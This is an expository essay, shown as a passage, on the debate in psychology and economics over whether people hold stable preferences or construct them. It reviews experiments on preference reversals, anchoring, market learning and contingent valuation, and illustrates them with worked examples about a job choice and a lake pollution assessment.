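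### When the choice changes the reasons

In both of these accounts, a person starts from considerations and arrives at a choice. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, found evidence that the emerging choice also influences the considerations. They model a decision as a network in which each job's good features support that job, and the job with more support strengthens its own good features and weakens its rival. If Nora leans slightly towards B, a short commute starts to seem more important to her, which makes B look better still. This continues until her view of the features fits one of the jobs. Psychologists call this process *constraint satisfaction*.

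In their first experiment, 80 students rated various commutes, offices, holidays and salaries before seeing any job offers. They then chose between offers from two department store chains. Splendor offered an 18-minute commute and a private office, but a salary slightly below the industry average and little holiday. Bonnie's Best paid $1,400 more and gave more holiday, but had a 40-minute commute and only a cubicle. To sway the choice, the researchers varied which company was in a lively part of town and which was in a dull industrial area. When Splendor had the better location, 92% of students chose it, and when it had the worse one, 72% chose Bonnie's Best.

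After choosing, the students rated the same features again. On the whole, they now found the features of the job they had chosen more attractive and those of the other job less attractive. It makes sense for a good location to affect which job someone takes, but it is harder to see why it should affect how much they mind working in a cubicle.

The students may have been justifying a decision they had already made, so the second experiment, with 80 other students, left out the locations and added a set of ratings before the final choice. The students read that they should hold off deciding because another company might buy one of the chains and eliminate its new jobs. The researchers combined the desirability ratings into a score from −1 to 1, with higher numbers favouring Splendor. Among students who eventually chose Bonnie's Best, the average went from −0.07 at the start to −0.22 while they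 were waiting and −0.27 after they had chosen. Among those who chose Splendor, it went from 0.06 to 0.07 to 0.11, changes too small to be statistically reliable, so only the Bonnie's Best group provides evidence that ratings shift before people commit themselves.

The shifts also fade. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2008), 28 students rated the features again a week after choosing, and their desirability ratings had returned to about where they started. Among 82 other students, who each made two such choices, the shifts disappeared within 15 minutes in three of the four groups of choosers. So a researcher who asked Nora about her priorities just after she chose job B would record a stronger liking for short commutes than one who asked the week before or after.

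These findings support the constructive view less than the titles suggest. The students' choices generally agreed with the ratings they had given at the start, and Simon and colleagues describe the shifts as amplifying existing preferences, not reversing them. They treat a person's initial evaluations of the attributes as fairly stable, and argue that the person constructs a gap between the options wide enough to decide with confidence. Reversals for single features would have been hard to find anyway, since almost everyone prefers a higher salary and a shorter commute. The students also had no real job at stake. The second set of questions named the companies, so some students may have minded the cubicle less because they remembered the salary that came with it.

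### How preferences settle

Someone buying their first baby stroller may not know whether they want a heavy one, which is probably stable, or a light one, which is easier to steer. A parent who has pushed a heavy stroller for two years knows which they prefer. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) use this example in *Constructing Stable Preferences* to argue that people construct their preferences when they are new to something and develop stable ones with experience.

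In one of Hoeffler and Ariely's experiments, 39 students made 12 choices, each among three microwave ovens that differed in price, capacity and power. They then rated all six ovens. Hoeffler and Ariely counted a choice as a violation if the student later gave a higher rating to another oven in the same set. Violations fell from 60% of choices in the first half to 49% in the second. The students also chose faster and expressed more certainty about how much each attribute mattered to them.

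Even the lower figure is high. Someone who picked one of three ovens at random would contradict their later ratings about two-thirds of the time, so the students began only a little above chance. Part of the improvement may also come from timing, because the later choices were made closer in time to the final ratings and would match them better even if preferences were still drifting rather than settling.

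Feeling certain is a poor guide to whether a preference has settled. In another experiment, 84 students learned about unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and the number of points they earned by listening. Some students began with easy choices, in which one noise earned more points than an otherwise identical one, while others began with hard choices that required trade-offs. Later, when everyone faced hard choices, those who had started with easy ones expressed stronger preferences. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that hard choices do more to stabilise preferences, although the total number of violations did not differ reliably between the two groups.

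### Arbitrary starting points

When a person's answers do settle, they may settle around a number unrelated to what the person wants. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students wrote down whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy one of the products. Students whose last two digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

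Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above a lesser one. The researchers call this combination *coherent arbitrariness* and explain it as follows. Suppose a student would accept any price from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for the better one. If her digits are 25, the price falls within her range for the ordinary wine, so the range doesn't determine her answer. She has to answer anyway, and for whatever reason she says yes. She must now value the ordinary wine at $25 or more, and the better wine at more than that. Her later answers are orderly because she remembers the first one and keeps to it.

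People might merely have been unsure what they would be getting, so to rule this out the researchers used an experience that participants could sample in full. They played a 30-second high-pitched scream to 132 people, then asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would do so for 50 cents. All of them then named the smallest payment they would accept for further screams of various lengths. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average, and the 50-cent group asked for 60. Both groups raised their price for longer screams in nearly the same proportions, and the gap between them did not close over nine rounds.

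An auction did not close the gap either. In groups of six to eight, 53 students bid for the chance to be paid to listen to screams, after a first question that mentioned either 10 cents or $1. Bids moved closer together within each group, but the 10-cent groups and the $1 groups did not converge. The average payment per scream was 8 cents in the former and 59 cents in the latter. Anyone watching a single auction would have seen buyers and sellers agree on a price and might have taken it for the real cost of listening.

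The last umpire can thus also explain consistent answers by memory, without assuming a preference that existed before the first question. Suppose Nora has never compared money with commuting time, and someone asks whether she would give up $8,000 a year to save 40 minutes a day. She says yes, almost on a whim, and remembers it. If she answers the next 20 questions in line with that trade-off, an analyst could fit a utility function to her answers without error. If she had said no at the start, a different function might have fitted just as well. As Ariely and colleagues point out, people who remembered all their choices and wanted to be transitive would never violate transitivity, whatever their first choice had been.

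Giving different people different starting points can help show whether they already had a price in mind, which asking one person more questions cannot do. Social security numbers have nothing to do with how much someone likes keyboards, so if the students already had a price in mind, those with high and low numbers should have offered the same amount on average.

The size of the effect is in doubt, however. Bergman and colleagues (2010) repeated the experiment with products and again found a significant effect, though it was weaker among people who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found only very weak effects for common goods and none for lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the experiment with unpleasant sounds and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The threefold difference in keyboard prices,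 from a single class of 55 students, is therefore a poor estimate of how much an arbitrary number usually shifts people's answers. The argument about consistency requires only that some first answers are partly arbitrary and that people then stick to them.

Even in the original experiments, the arbitrary part was mostly the amount of money students attached to each item. Their ranking of the keyboard over the trackball hardly depended on their social security numbers, although it may have reflected what they knew about shop prices. In a version with longer screams, 90 students also ranked the sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or buying spoiled milk. Students with high social security numbers had asked for more money to listen, but they did not rank the sound as any more annoying. However, *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein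 and Prelec, reports three further studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

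## The case that stable preferences lie underneath

Someone can accept all of these experiments and still believe that people have stable underlying preferences. The tasks were unfamiliar, so people's first answers may be poor reports of what they want. On this view, the test is whether their answers settle down once they have had practice and a reason to take care.

### Finding out what you want

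Charles Plott, who with David Grether had tried and failed to discredit preference reversals in the 1970s, gave this view its best-known statement in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). His *discovered preference hypothesis* holds that each person has coherent preferences but has to find out what they are. In an unfamiliar task, people are open to all sorts of bias. As Sugden summarises the idea in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024), with enough experience and incentive they arrive at "considered choices" that reflect what they wanted all along.

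Plott conceded in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice. He kept the theory because no rival theory accomplished as much. Economists had used it to build successful models of bidding and speculation, and to design new institutions.

Some striking results support Plott's hypothesis. Chu and Chu (1990) used participants as money pumps, so they lost real money whenever their choices and prices conflicted. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reports that participants quickly learned to give answers nobody could exploit, and applied the lesson to new bets. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) found that the lesson carried over even to imaginary choices about experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, where inconsistency cost nothing. People changed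 mainly by lowering their price for the long shot, as Plott would expect if that price had been the mistake.

But any consistent set of answers protects people from a money pump. Nora chose job A, although her matching answer of $53,000 favoured job B. She could avoid losing money by raising her figure above $56,000 or by choosing B, and the penalty gives her no reason to prefer one remedy to the other. Cherry and Shogren (2007) got similar effects just by teaching people about money pumps with made-up examples. Such a lesson can show people that conflicting answers lose money, but it's hard to see how it could teach them about their own tastes. Loomes and colleagues add that outside the laboratory, people rarely meet an open money pump except in a confidence trick.

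In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1993), Cox and Grether studied reversals in both auctions and individual decisions. Slovic credits them, along with Chu and Chu, with eradicating reversals. Loomes and colleagues describe the auction result more cautiously, saying that reversals became less lopsided over the rounds and, to a lesser extent, less frequent.

### Does a market reveal a preference or train one?

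Cox and Grether used second-price selling auctions, in which each seller names the lowest price they would accept, and the seller who names the lowest price is paid the second-lowest. Suppose five people ask £3, £4, £5, £6 and £7 for a long-shot bet. The announced price is £4, which is below the median of £5. If these people have no firm value for the bet and each moves halfway towards the announced price, they will ask £3.50, £4, £4.50, £5 and £5.50 in the next round. The median has dropped by 50p, though nobody has learned anything about the bet or about themselves.

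Loomes and colleagues call this *shaping*. It should affect long shots most, because people can reasonably disagree more about the value of a bet with a large prize. Long-shot prices would fall further than other prices, and reversals would become rarer without anyone discovering a preference. Cox and Grether's own data show signs of shaping, since participants asked for more after seeing higher market prices.

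Knetsch, Tang and Thaler (2001) ran repeated ten-person auctions for coffee mugs. When the second-highest bid set the price, buyers raised their offers over the rounds and sellers lowered their demands, so the two sides seemed to be converging on a mug's true value. When the ninth-highest bid set the price, buyers lowered their offers and sellers raised their demands. If practice had been revealing what a mug was worth to each person, changing the pricing rule shouldn't have reversed the trend.

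Loomes and colleagues tried to control for shaping in an experiment with 175 students, who traded in groups of five or seven. The middle bid or demand set the price, so traders who drifted towards it would not systematically push prices up or down. The long shot offered a 19% chance of £18, and the safer bet an 81% chance of £4. Each auction ran for six rounds, and at the end everyone chose between the two bets.

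| Prices used | Reversal | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | Chose safer bet, priced long shot higher | 49 | 42 |
| Selling | Chose long shot, priced safer bet higher | 10 | 19 |
| Buying | Chose safer bet, priced long shot higher | 39 | 41 |
| Buying | Chose long shot, priced safer bet higher | 10 | 12 |

The total number of reversals rose slightly in both kinds of auction, but the same practice reduced another anomaly. People usually demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it, yet by the sixth round the market prices in the buying and selling auctions no longer differed reliably. Market experience evidently changes what people say, but it doesn't move all their answers towards a single consistent ranking.

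Plott's side can fairly reply that a market corrects only mistakes that cost traders money. A seller who values a bet at £3 but asks £6 loses nothing if the market price is £2, so has no reason to reconsider. Only the traders whose bids or demands set the price should end up near their true values. Loomes and colleagues therefore looked at those traders separately. In the selling auctions, these traders valued the long shot at 1.62 times as much as the safer bet in round 1 and 1.27 times as much in round 6. In the buying auctions, the ratio was 1.27 in both rounds. Too few reversals occurred at the level of whole markets for a useful statistical test.

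Another reply is that trading a bet isn't the same as playing it, and nobody in this experiment played a bet until all the decisions were over. *Preference Discovery*, which models how people learn their tastes, uses Braga and Starmer's 2005 distinction between *institutional learning*, about objective circumstances, and *value learning*, about one's own tastes. Six rounds of an auction provide plenty of institutional learning but little value learning, whereas parents who push a stroller for two years get a lot of value learning.

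In the model, people's choices become more consistent with a stable ranking as they learn what they value, but this learning can stop too soon and leave them with the wrong ranking, sometimes for life. People are most likely to miss their true tastes for things they rarely encounter or expect to dislike. Someone who is sure they hate oysters may always avoid them and never learn otherwise. So even if true preferences exist, consistent behaviour doesn't show that a person has found them.

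Sugden, who tested Plott's hypothesis with Cubitt, Starmer and Loomes in the late 1990s and early 2000s, reports that violations of expected utility theory often persisted through repeated, paid experience. *Preference learning versus coherent arbitrariness*, a survey study by Bateman, Burgess and colleagues (2006), compared three possibilities: that people start with well-formed values, that they learn them through repetition, and that an arbitrary first number governs their later answers. The results favoured learning, which fits Plott's hypothesis better than Sugden's findings do.

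### Preferences that experiments overlook

The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson helped build the case for constructed preferences, but in 2008 he argued that his field had overstated it. He defined *inherent preferences* as components or dispositions that remain stable in a person over a long period and exist even before anyone tests them. His example was a pillow that attracted him at once, as if it had activated a preference he didn't know he had.

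Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift largely agree in *The Synthesis of Preference*. They write that researchers make their names with surprising effects and design their materials to produce them. Most experiments measure a single decision in an artificial setting and don't check whether the effect lasts. Lichtenstein and Slovic's specially designed bets, for example, can prove that procedure invariance fails, but they can't show how often it fails in ordinary life.

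Kivetz and colleagues also point out that many of the effects presuppose stable preferences. Suppose Nora receives a further offer, D, with a salary of $62,000 and a 70-minute commute. D is worse than A in both respects, so she should ignore it, but adding an option like this often makes the better one more popular. Marketing researchers call this *asymmetric dominance*. The effect can influence Nora only if she already prefers more money to less and a shorter commute to a longer one.

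Tversky and Simonson had proposed a formula in 1993 that has room for both kinds of preference:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ·g(x, S)

Here v(x) is the stable value of an option x, g(x, S) is what it gains or loses from the set of options S in which it appears, and θ is the weight of that context. Suppose v is 5 for job A and 6 for job B, and the presence of D gives A a bonus of 2. If θ is 1, A scores 7 and Nora takes it. If θ is 0.4, A scores 5.8 and she takes B. Whether her preference is inherent or constructed becomes a matter of degree. But Nora always chooses in some context, so an analyst has to decide which set of offers counts as neutral before measuring v.

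Kivetz and colleagues think that people have stable dispositions towards broad qualities, such as comfort or speed, and often construct the link from these to particular product features. Nobody could have had a preference about the Nintendo Wii's motion-sensitive remote before encountering one, but people may already have had a lasting taste for lifelike games. Similarly, a child who has never eaten chocolate may have a disposition towards sweet food and prefer chocolate to broccoli at the first taste. Kivetz and colleagues thus accept much of the case for constructed preferences, since Nora can have a lifelong taste for comfort and still have no view on whether 40 minutes a day is worth $8,000.

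They also admit that their claim is hard to test. Simonson's pillow may have awakened a dormant preference, or something about the shop may have influenced him without his noticing.

In *Beyond Introspection*, Bilovich (2018) found that British shoppers' hypothetical choices of familiar products, such as milk and eggs, closely matched sales data from a large supermarket chain. But when shoppers reported directly which features mattered to them, different methods gave conflicting answers, even about the most important feature. This is roughly what we would expect if people had steady preferences that guided their purchases but reported them poorly. However, the hypothetical answers and the sales data were both choices, so their agreement doesn't show that preferences stay stable when the response mode changes. Bilovich's study of political attitudes provides stronger evidence on this point.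 Urban Pakistanis' views of the United States came out much the same whether he measured them directly or indirectly, and pro-American advertisements did not shift them.

### Noise that looks like a bias

The noise in a random utility model can't explain errors that mostly go in one direction. Some economists now place the noise earlier, when a person takes in the numbers. In their accounts of *cognitive imprecision*, apparent biases result from stable values combined with a rough grasp of the problem.

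Take someone who values a bet at exactly its expected value, but who has only a vague sense of how likely "19%" is. If most probabilities they deal with lie around 50%, it makes sense to shade a vague impression in that direction. The best estimate is

estimate = β × impression + (1 − β) × typical value, where β = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

In this formula σ is the spread of the probabilities the person usually meets, and ν is the spread of the noise. (It treats both as bell-shaped, which is only an approximation for probabilities.) If σ is 0.2 and ν is 0.1, then β is 0.04/0.05, or 0.8. For the bets in Loomes and colleagues' experiment, this gives on average:

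| Bet | Stated probability | Estimate | Expected value | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot, £18 | 0.19 | 0.252 | £3.42 | £4.54 |
| Safer bet, £4 | 0.81 | 0.748 | £3.24 | £2.99 |

This person overprices the long shot and underprices the safer bet even without a taste for risk. The students' average prices differed from expected value in the same directions.

The economists Khaw, Li and Woodford apply this reasoning to sums of money. People who perceive prizes as closer to a typical amount than they are will seem averse to small risks even if they value every dollar equally. Enke and Graeber measured the uncertainty directly by asking people how sure they were that their answer was the best one for them. The less certain people were, the less their valuations of a bet varied with the stated probability.

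Compression towards the middle explains wrong prices, but not reversals. A person who used 0.252 and 0.748 when choosing would choose the long shot too. To get a reversal, the noise or the way people deal with it has to differ between choosing and pricing. Collins and James (2015) combine noise with such a difference in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*. They found fewer reversals when participants valued a bet by naming an equally good probability of winning than when they named an equally good sum of money. Scale compatibility predicts much the same, so the finding doesn't favour the noise account over it.

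Randomness without a response-mode effect seems insufficient to explain preference reversals. *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* examines a model in which a person draws one of several preference orderings at random for each question. The model can produce more reversals in one direction than the other only if the orderings follow a distribution that is hard to justify, and that distribution can't explain why reversals become more symmetrical with repetition.

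The example with bets also carries over only partly. "19%" has a correct reading, so a person can be wrong about it. Nora is unsure how much 40 minutes a day matters to her. A believer in stable preferences will say that she has an imprecise sense of a definite value, but she has no printed figure to check her impression against.

### When people see the conflict

If inconsistent answers are errors, people should want to correct them. Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory as an alternative to expected utility theory in 1979, but in the same paper they asserted that people normally correct such inconsistencies when they notice them. Sugden observes that they gave no evidence for this.

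A famous case is that of the statistician Leonard Savage, who fell for a version of Allais's problem. As Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, recount, he preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 but Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, in violation of his own axioms. He then rewrote the gambles as prizes for 100 numbered lottery tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
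|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Within each pair, the two gambles pay the same on tickets 12 to 100. On the other 11 tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3 and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. Savage decided that he preferred Gamble 3 after all, though he still felt drawn to his first answers. Switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 would also have satisfied the axioms, so he can't have learned from them which of his two answers was the mistake.

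More recently, the economists Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked participants which axioms they wanted their choices to satisfy, had them choose between lotteries, and then showed them any conflicts. Many people endorsed the standard axioms and revised their choices to fit. This is better evidence than Savage's introspection that people regard breaking the axioms as a mistake. Similarly, most of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students changed an answer when an interviewer pressed them. But people can want to be consistent without having had a consistent ranking beforehand.

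The direction of the revisions is more informative. In a 2015 email exchange that Sugden published, Kahneman described some informal observations. People are less willing to buy a theatre ticket if they have lost the original than if they have lost the same amount in cash. When Kahneman and Tversky asked about the lost ticket first and the lost money right after, people often switched from not buying to buying. When the order was reversed, they bought both times. Kahneman concluded that people saw the answer about money as closer to what they really wanted.

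He got a different result with a choice between public health programmes, described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. People who saw their two answers side by side were "dumbfounded", and neither description felt more truthful. If these observations hold up, there is an underlying preference behind only some inconsistent answers.

### Subtracting the errors

To judge which policies make people better off, many economists need to know what those people want. Infante and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, call a common response to the experiments *preference purification*. The economist treats a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes, works out what the person would have chosen without them, and uses the result to measure the person's welfare.

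Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges", appeal to the choices people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker propose a more mathematical method. In their example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's inconsistent survey answers. The doctor fits a model of the answers that includes biases, such as overweighting small probabilities, and then sets the biases to zero. For the long shot above, an analyst would infer from the price of £4.54 that the person had treated a 19% chance as 25.2%, then recalculate with 19% to get £3.42.

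This is reasonable when everyone agrees on what counts as an error. Infante and colleagues accept, for instance, that households that pick the more expensive of two tariffs for identical electricity have made a mistake. But students in one experiment valued a coffee mug at about $7.12 when selling one they owned, and at only $3.12 when choosing between a mug and money. It seems silly for ownership to double the value, but it isn't clear which figure is wrong.

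Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats a human being as an *inner rational agent* inside a psychological shell. The agent has coherent preferences, which the shell distorts through lapses of attention and self-control. Psychologists' theories describe how processes such as attention and memory produce choices, and contain no such agent. Kahneman had made a related complaint about Plott in 1996, that a psychologist can't take consistent choices for granted and explain only the lapses. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue, and the same cue helps them judge distances accurately on a clear day, so a good theory of vision has to explain the accurate judgements too.

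Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited knowledge, intelligence and willpower. SuperReasoner knows exactly how cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it, but he may not be able to work out how to weigh one against the other. If he can't, and he feels drawn to whatever is in front, he makes no error by taking it. So Joe's choice might still depend on the display even if every flaw in his reasoning were removed.

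Hausman replied that one can identify a preference without supposing any inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, then health and appearance matter more to him than sweets, and choosing the cake was a mistake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer that Joe may regret the cake when he looks in the mirror, yet regret the fruit if he finds at the cafeteria that he hasn't brought enough money for cake. Hausman's argument still needs a reason to treat the first regret, rather than the second, as evidence of what Joe prefers.

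In the emails to Sugden, Kahneman replied that Joe can say so himself. People often feel that some of their choices express their true self better than others, typically those they make when they are calm and have time to think. Kahneman did not claim that these preferences were complete or fully consistent. Sugden doubted that people's views about their true selves are any more stable than their other views. Both men recognised that this was largely an empirical question.

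Some versions of the programme assume less about underlying preferences. Bernheim and Rangel rank two options only if the person prefers the same one under all conditions. They exclude choices made when the person couldn't pay attention or process information properly. Other pairs stay unranked, so their method doesn't assume that Joe secretly prefers fruit, but it also can't be used to decide where to put the cake. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim 2021) answers Sugden's criticisms of the field at length.

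The objection works against anyone who assumes that removing errors leaves a complete ranking. It doesn't show that people have no stable preferences, and the electricity example depends on their having one. It also doesn't establish how many everyday choices resemble the tariffs rather than the cake.

### Observations that would separate the views

Consistent and inconsistent answers both fit either view. Regret also fits both, since it could mean that a choice was a mistake or that the person now weighs things differently.

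Other observations could tell them apart, as long as researchers vary something that ought to be irrelevant to what people want:

| What researchers vary | If a stable preference lies underneath | If people construct it |
|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary starting number, followed by long experience of the thing itself | Groups converge | Groups can stay apart |
| The pricing rule in a repeated auction | Values settle in the same place | Values follow the announced prices |
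| The order in which people see their own conflicting answers | They settle on the same answer either way | The final answer depends on the order, or they can't decide |
| Time and help with the numbers | Choices and prices come to agree | They can still disagree |

The results so far are mixed. Prices for listening to screams did not converge over nine rounds, and traders' values for mugs depended on the auction rule, but most of Kahneman's theatre-goers bought the ticket whichever question came first. Someone who believes in stable preferences can always say that participants needed more practice, so the hypothesis is testable only if they specify in advance how much practice is enough.

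## How decision analysts responded

Decision analysts help people and organisations with hard choices by breaking each choice into parts and attaching numbers to them. They can't wait for psychologists and economists to settle whether stable preferences exist, because their clients have to decide now. Lichtenstein and Slovic also worked on the practical problem of what an analyst should do with a client who may not yet have the preferences the analysis requires.

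### Values that come from the question

In *Knowing What You Want*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1980) challenged an assumption they called "an article of faith" among researchers who study values: that people have reasonably well-defined opinions about what is desirable, and that careful questioning brings these out. Fischhoff and his co-authors thought people's values on complex and unfamiliar matters are often *labile*, meaning that they shift with small changes in how a question is posed.

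When people don't know what they want, the questioner can create the values that the questionnaire records. A confusing question adds random error, and a hint about the "correct" answer pushes everyone's answers in the same direction. A questioner can also make people's judgements too extreme by suggesting that their opinions are clearer and more coherent than they are. An analyst can reduce random error by asking again, but false coherence is hard to detect because the answers are consistent with one another.

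Fischhoff and his co-authors concluded that there may be no substitute for an interactive procedure in which the questioner openly helps the respondent form values and put them into words. They added that even with the greatest care, some people's values may remain inconsistent, and those people may have to admit that they don't know what they want and plan accordingly. Nora, for example, could ask to try job B for a month before signing anything.

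In a 1991 article, *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?*, Fischhoff described a range from *articulated values*, which people already hold for whatever question comes up, to *basic values*, general commitments from which they have to work out an answer to any specific question. People are most likely to have articulated values on familiar matters that affect them directly and have only a few consequences, all of a similar kind. Nora knows without thinking that she would rather have $64,000 than $56,000 for the same job. But she has to work out whether an extra $8,000 is worth the longer commute, and she would have more to work out if she didn't know how long either company would survive.

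Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, state that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation. Kivetz and colleagues came close to this position while defending stable preferences, since a lifelong taste for comfort is a basic value. The distinction between articulated and basic values also affects what counts as a mistake. People can misreport an articulated value, while those with only basic values can reason badly from them, for instance by forgetting a consequence. But if their basic values don't settle the matter, they can also reason well on two occasions and reach different answers.

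### Putting a price on clean air

Environmental economists often need a dollar value for something that nobody sells, such as a cleaner lake. In a *contingent valuation* survey, they describe an imaginary market for it and ask people what they would pay. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) traces the importance of these surveys to a 1989 US appeals court ruling on claims against polluters. The court gave values that people state in surveys the same legal standing as values inferred from their behaviour, and it allowed claims to include the value people place on a resource they never use.

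Gregory and colleagues rank goods by how much practice people have in buying them, from groceries to appliances, cars and homes. In their ranking, the link between what people value and what they would pay weakens as practice decreases. The researchers suspect there may be no link at all for wilderness or an endangered species. People can care strongly about such things without having any dollar figure in mind.

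Irwin, Slovic and colleagues (1993) compared cleaner air with better consumer goods in *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*. In one comparison that Slovic describes, 41% of participants chose cleaner air over a computer upgrade but put a higher price on the upgrade. The researchers had predicted this from the prominence effect and scale compatibility. People can give nobler reasons for choosing clean air, while a computer brings prices to mind. In some of the choices, the researchers asked which improvement people would pay more for, so the conflict is not simply between what people consider important and what they would spend money on.

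An older study shows that people can have a firm opinion about how serious a loss is without having a definite dollar value in mind. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1979) asked people to rate the seriousness of the loss to society from a death by each of 34 causes, as a multiple of a standard loss that was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. If people had a dollar value in mind, the second group's multiples should have been 100 times as large. But the average multiple for a death caused by alcohol was 0.91 in the first group and 0.89 in the second, which implies values of $910,000 and $8,900. Across all the causes, the two groups' averages had a correlation of 0.94.

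As with the students and their social security numbers, the relative values were orderly but the dollar amounts were close to arbitrary. Gregory and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations. For example, people may have read the standard as "a serious loss" and paid little attention to the figure.

Surveys also produce an *embedding effect*, in which people value part of something almost as highly as the whole. Kahneman and Knetsch found that residents of Toronto would pay nearly as much to maintain fishing in a small area of Ontario as in all the province's lakes. They concluded that people were buying moral satisfaction, which a small good cause provides almost as well as a large one. *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) similarly interprets dollar answers in these surveys, and the punitive damages that jurors set, as expressions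 of attitudes. On this view, someone can have a settled attitude towards a lake without having a price for it.

Some of these inconsistencies may be misunderstandings. In another survey, people offered about the same amount for the health benefits of cleaner air, for better visibility, and for all the improvements together. They apparently assumed that air clean enough to improve their health would also be clearer, although the researchers had not mentioned this. Fischhoff, Welch and Frederick warn in *Construal Processes in Preference Assessment* that people who misunderstand or mistrust an offer may evaluate a different one. Such people could have consistent preferences about the offer they thought they were evaluating. Misunderstanding explains the reversals between clean air and computers less easily, because people would have to misread the same improvement differently when choosing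 and when pricing.

### Architects and archaeologists

Many economists replied that surveys give valid results if researchers conduct them carefully. They could cite tests on goods with a market, where survey values roughly matched prices, and comparisons in which different valuation methods agreed to within about 50%. Gregory and colleagues accepted this as evidence in the surveys' favour. But a valid measure should also be unaffected by irrelevant details, and survey values change with how the question is asked. A lake has no market price to show which answer is right, and Gregory and colleagues thought that no dollar value for it exists until someone asks for one.

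They therefore proposed to judge the procedure, since there was nothing to check its result against. A survey designer, they wrote, should work less like an archaeologist uncovering what is already there and more like an architect building "a defensible expression of value". They chose *multiattribute utility theory*, a standard tool of decision analysis, as the building method. By its central theorem, if a person's choices satisfy certain axioms, an analyst can give each aspect of an option a number and combine the numbers so that preferred options score higher.

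Gregory and colleagues illustrate the method with a pollutant dumped in Lake Michigan. The analyst first assembles between three and ten groups, each of three to seven people with similar interests, such as members of an environmental organisation or of the local chamber of commerce. Experts tell them what has happened to the lake, and the groups say what about it matters to them. The death of many fish might matter because it makes the beaches ugly, reduces genetic diversity or costs people their jobs. Suppose that the groups settle on three attributes, and that one resident scores the damage from 0 (none) to 100 (the worst case). All the figures here are invented:

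| Attribute | Worst case | This spill | Damage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native fish species lost | 4 | 1 | 25 |
| Income lost by fishing companies | $6 million | $3 million | 50 |
| Dead fish per acre of beach | 4,000 | 2,000 | 60 |

The last score is above 50 because, to her, the first 2,000 dead fish do more than half of the harm.

Next come the weights. She says that the worst case for species is twice as bad as the worst case for fishing income, which in turn is four times as bad as the worst case for the beaches. This implies that losing the species is eight times as bad as having the dirtiest beaches. The analyst checks by asking about that pair directly, and she says five times. The analyst points out the conflict, and she decides that eight is right after all. Her weights are then 8, 4 and 1, and the total damage is

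(8 × 25) + (4 × 50) + (1 × 60) = 460 points

To convert points into dollars, the analyst needs one loss whose dollar cost is known. The worst case for fishing is 4 × 100 = 400 points and costs the companies $6 million, so each point is worth $15,000. At that rate, the spill did $6.9 million of damage. In practice, an analyst would compare several such conversions.

Adding up the points is valid only if the attributes are *value independent*, meaning that how bad one kind of damage is doesn't depend on the level of the others. If the resident minded dead fish on the beach only when the fishing companies were also suffering, the sum would be wrong. Gregory and colleagues advise analysts to test for value independence repeatedly, since a failed test may mean that people care about something missing from the list of attributes.

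The resident could have removed the conflict by changing any one of her three answers:

| Comparison she changes | New weights (species, fishing, beaches) | Points | Value of a point | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species and beaches, from 5 to 8 | 8, 4, 1 | 460 | $15,000 | $6.9 million |
| Species and fishing, from 2 to 1.25 | 5, 4, 1 | 385 | $15,000 | $5.8 million |
| Fishing and beaches, from 4 to 2.5 | 5, 2.5, 1 | 310 | $24,000 | $7.4 million |

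Each row is consistent, and the check gives her no reason to prefer one row to another. Savage was in the same position with his gambles.

Economists tended to accept people's overall valuations and distrust their values for separate components. Gregory and colleagues argued for the reverse, because people who judge something complex as a whole usually rely on fewer of its features than they think. But the weights people give to features also depend on how they are asked, as Bilovich found with his shoppers. Although breaking a decision into parts makes each question easier, it leaves the analyst with a larger number of unstable answers to combine.

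### Why keep a utility function?

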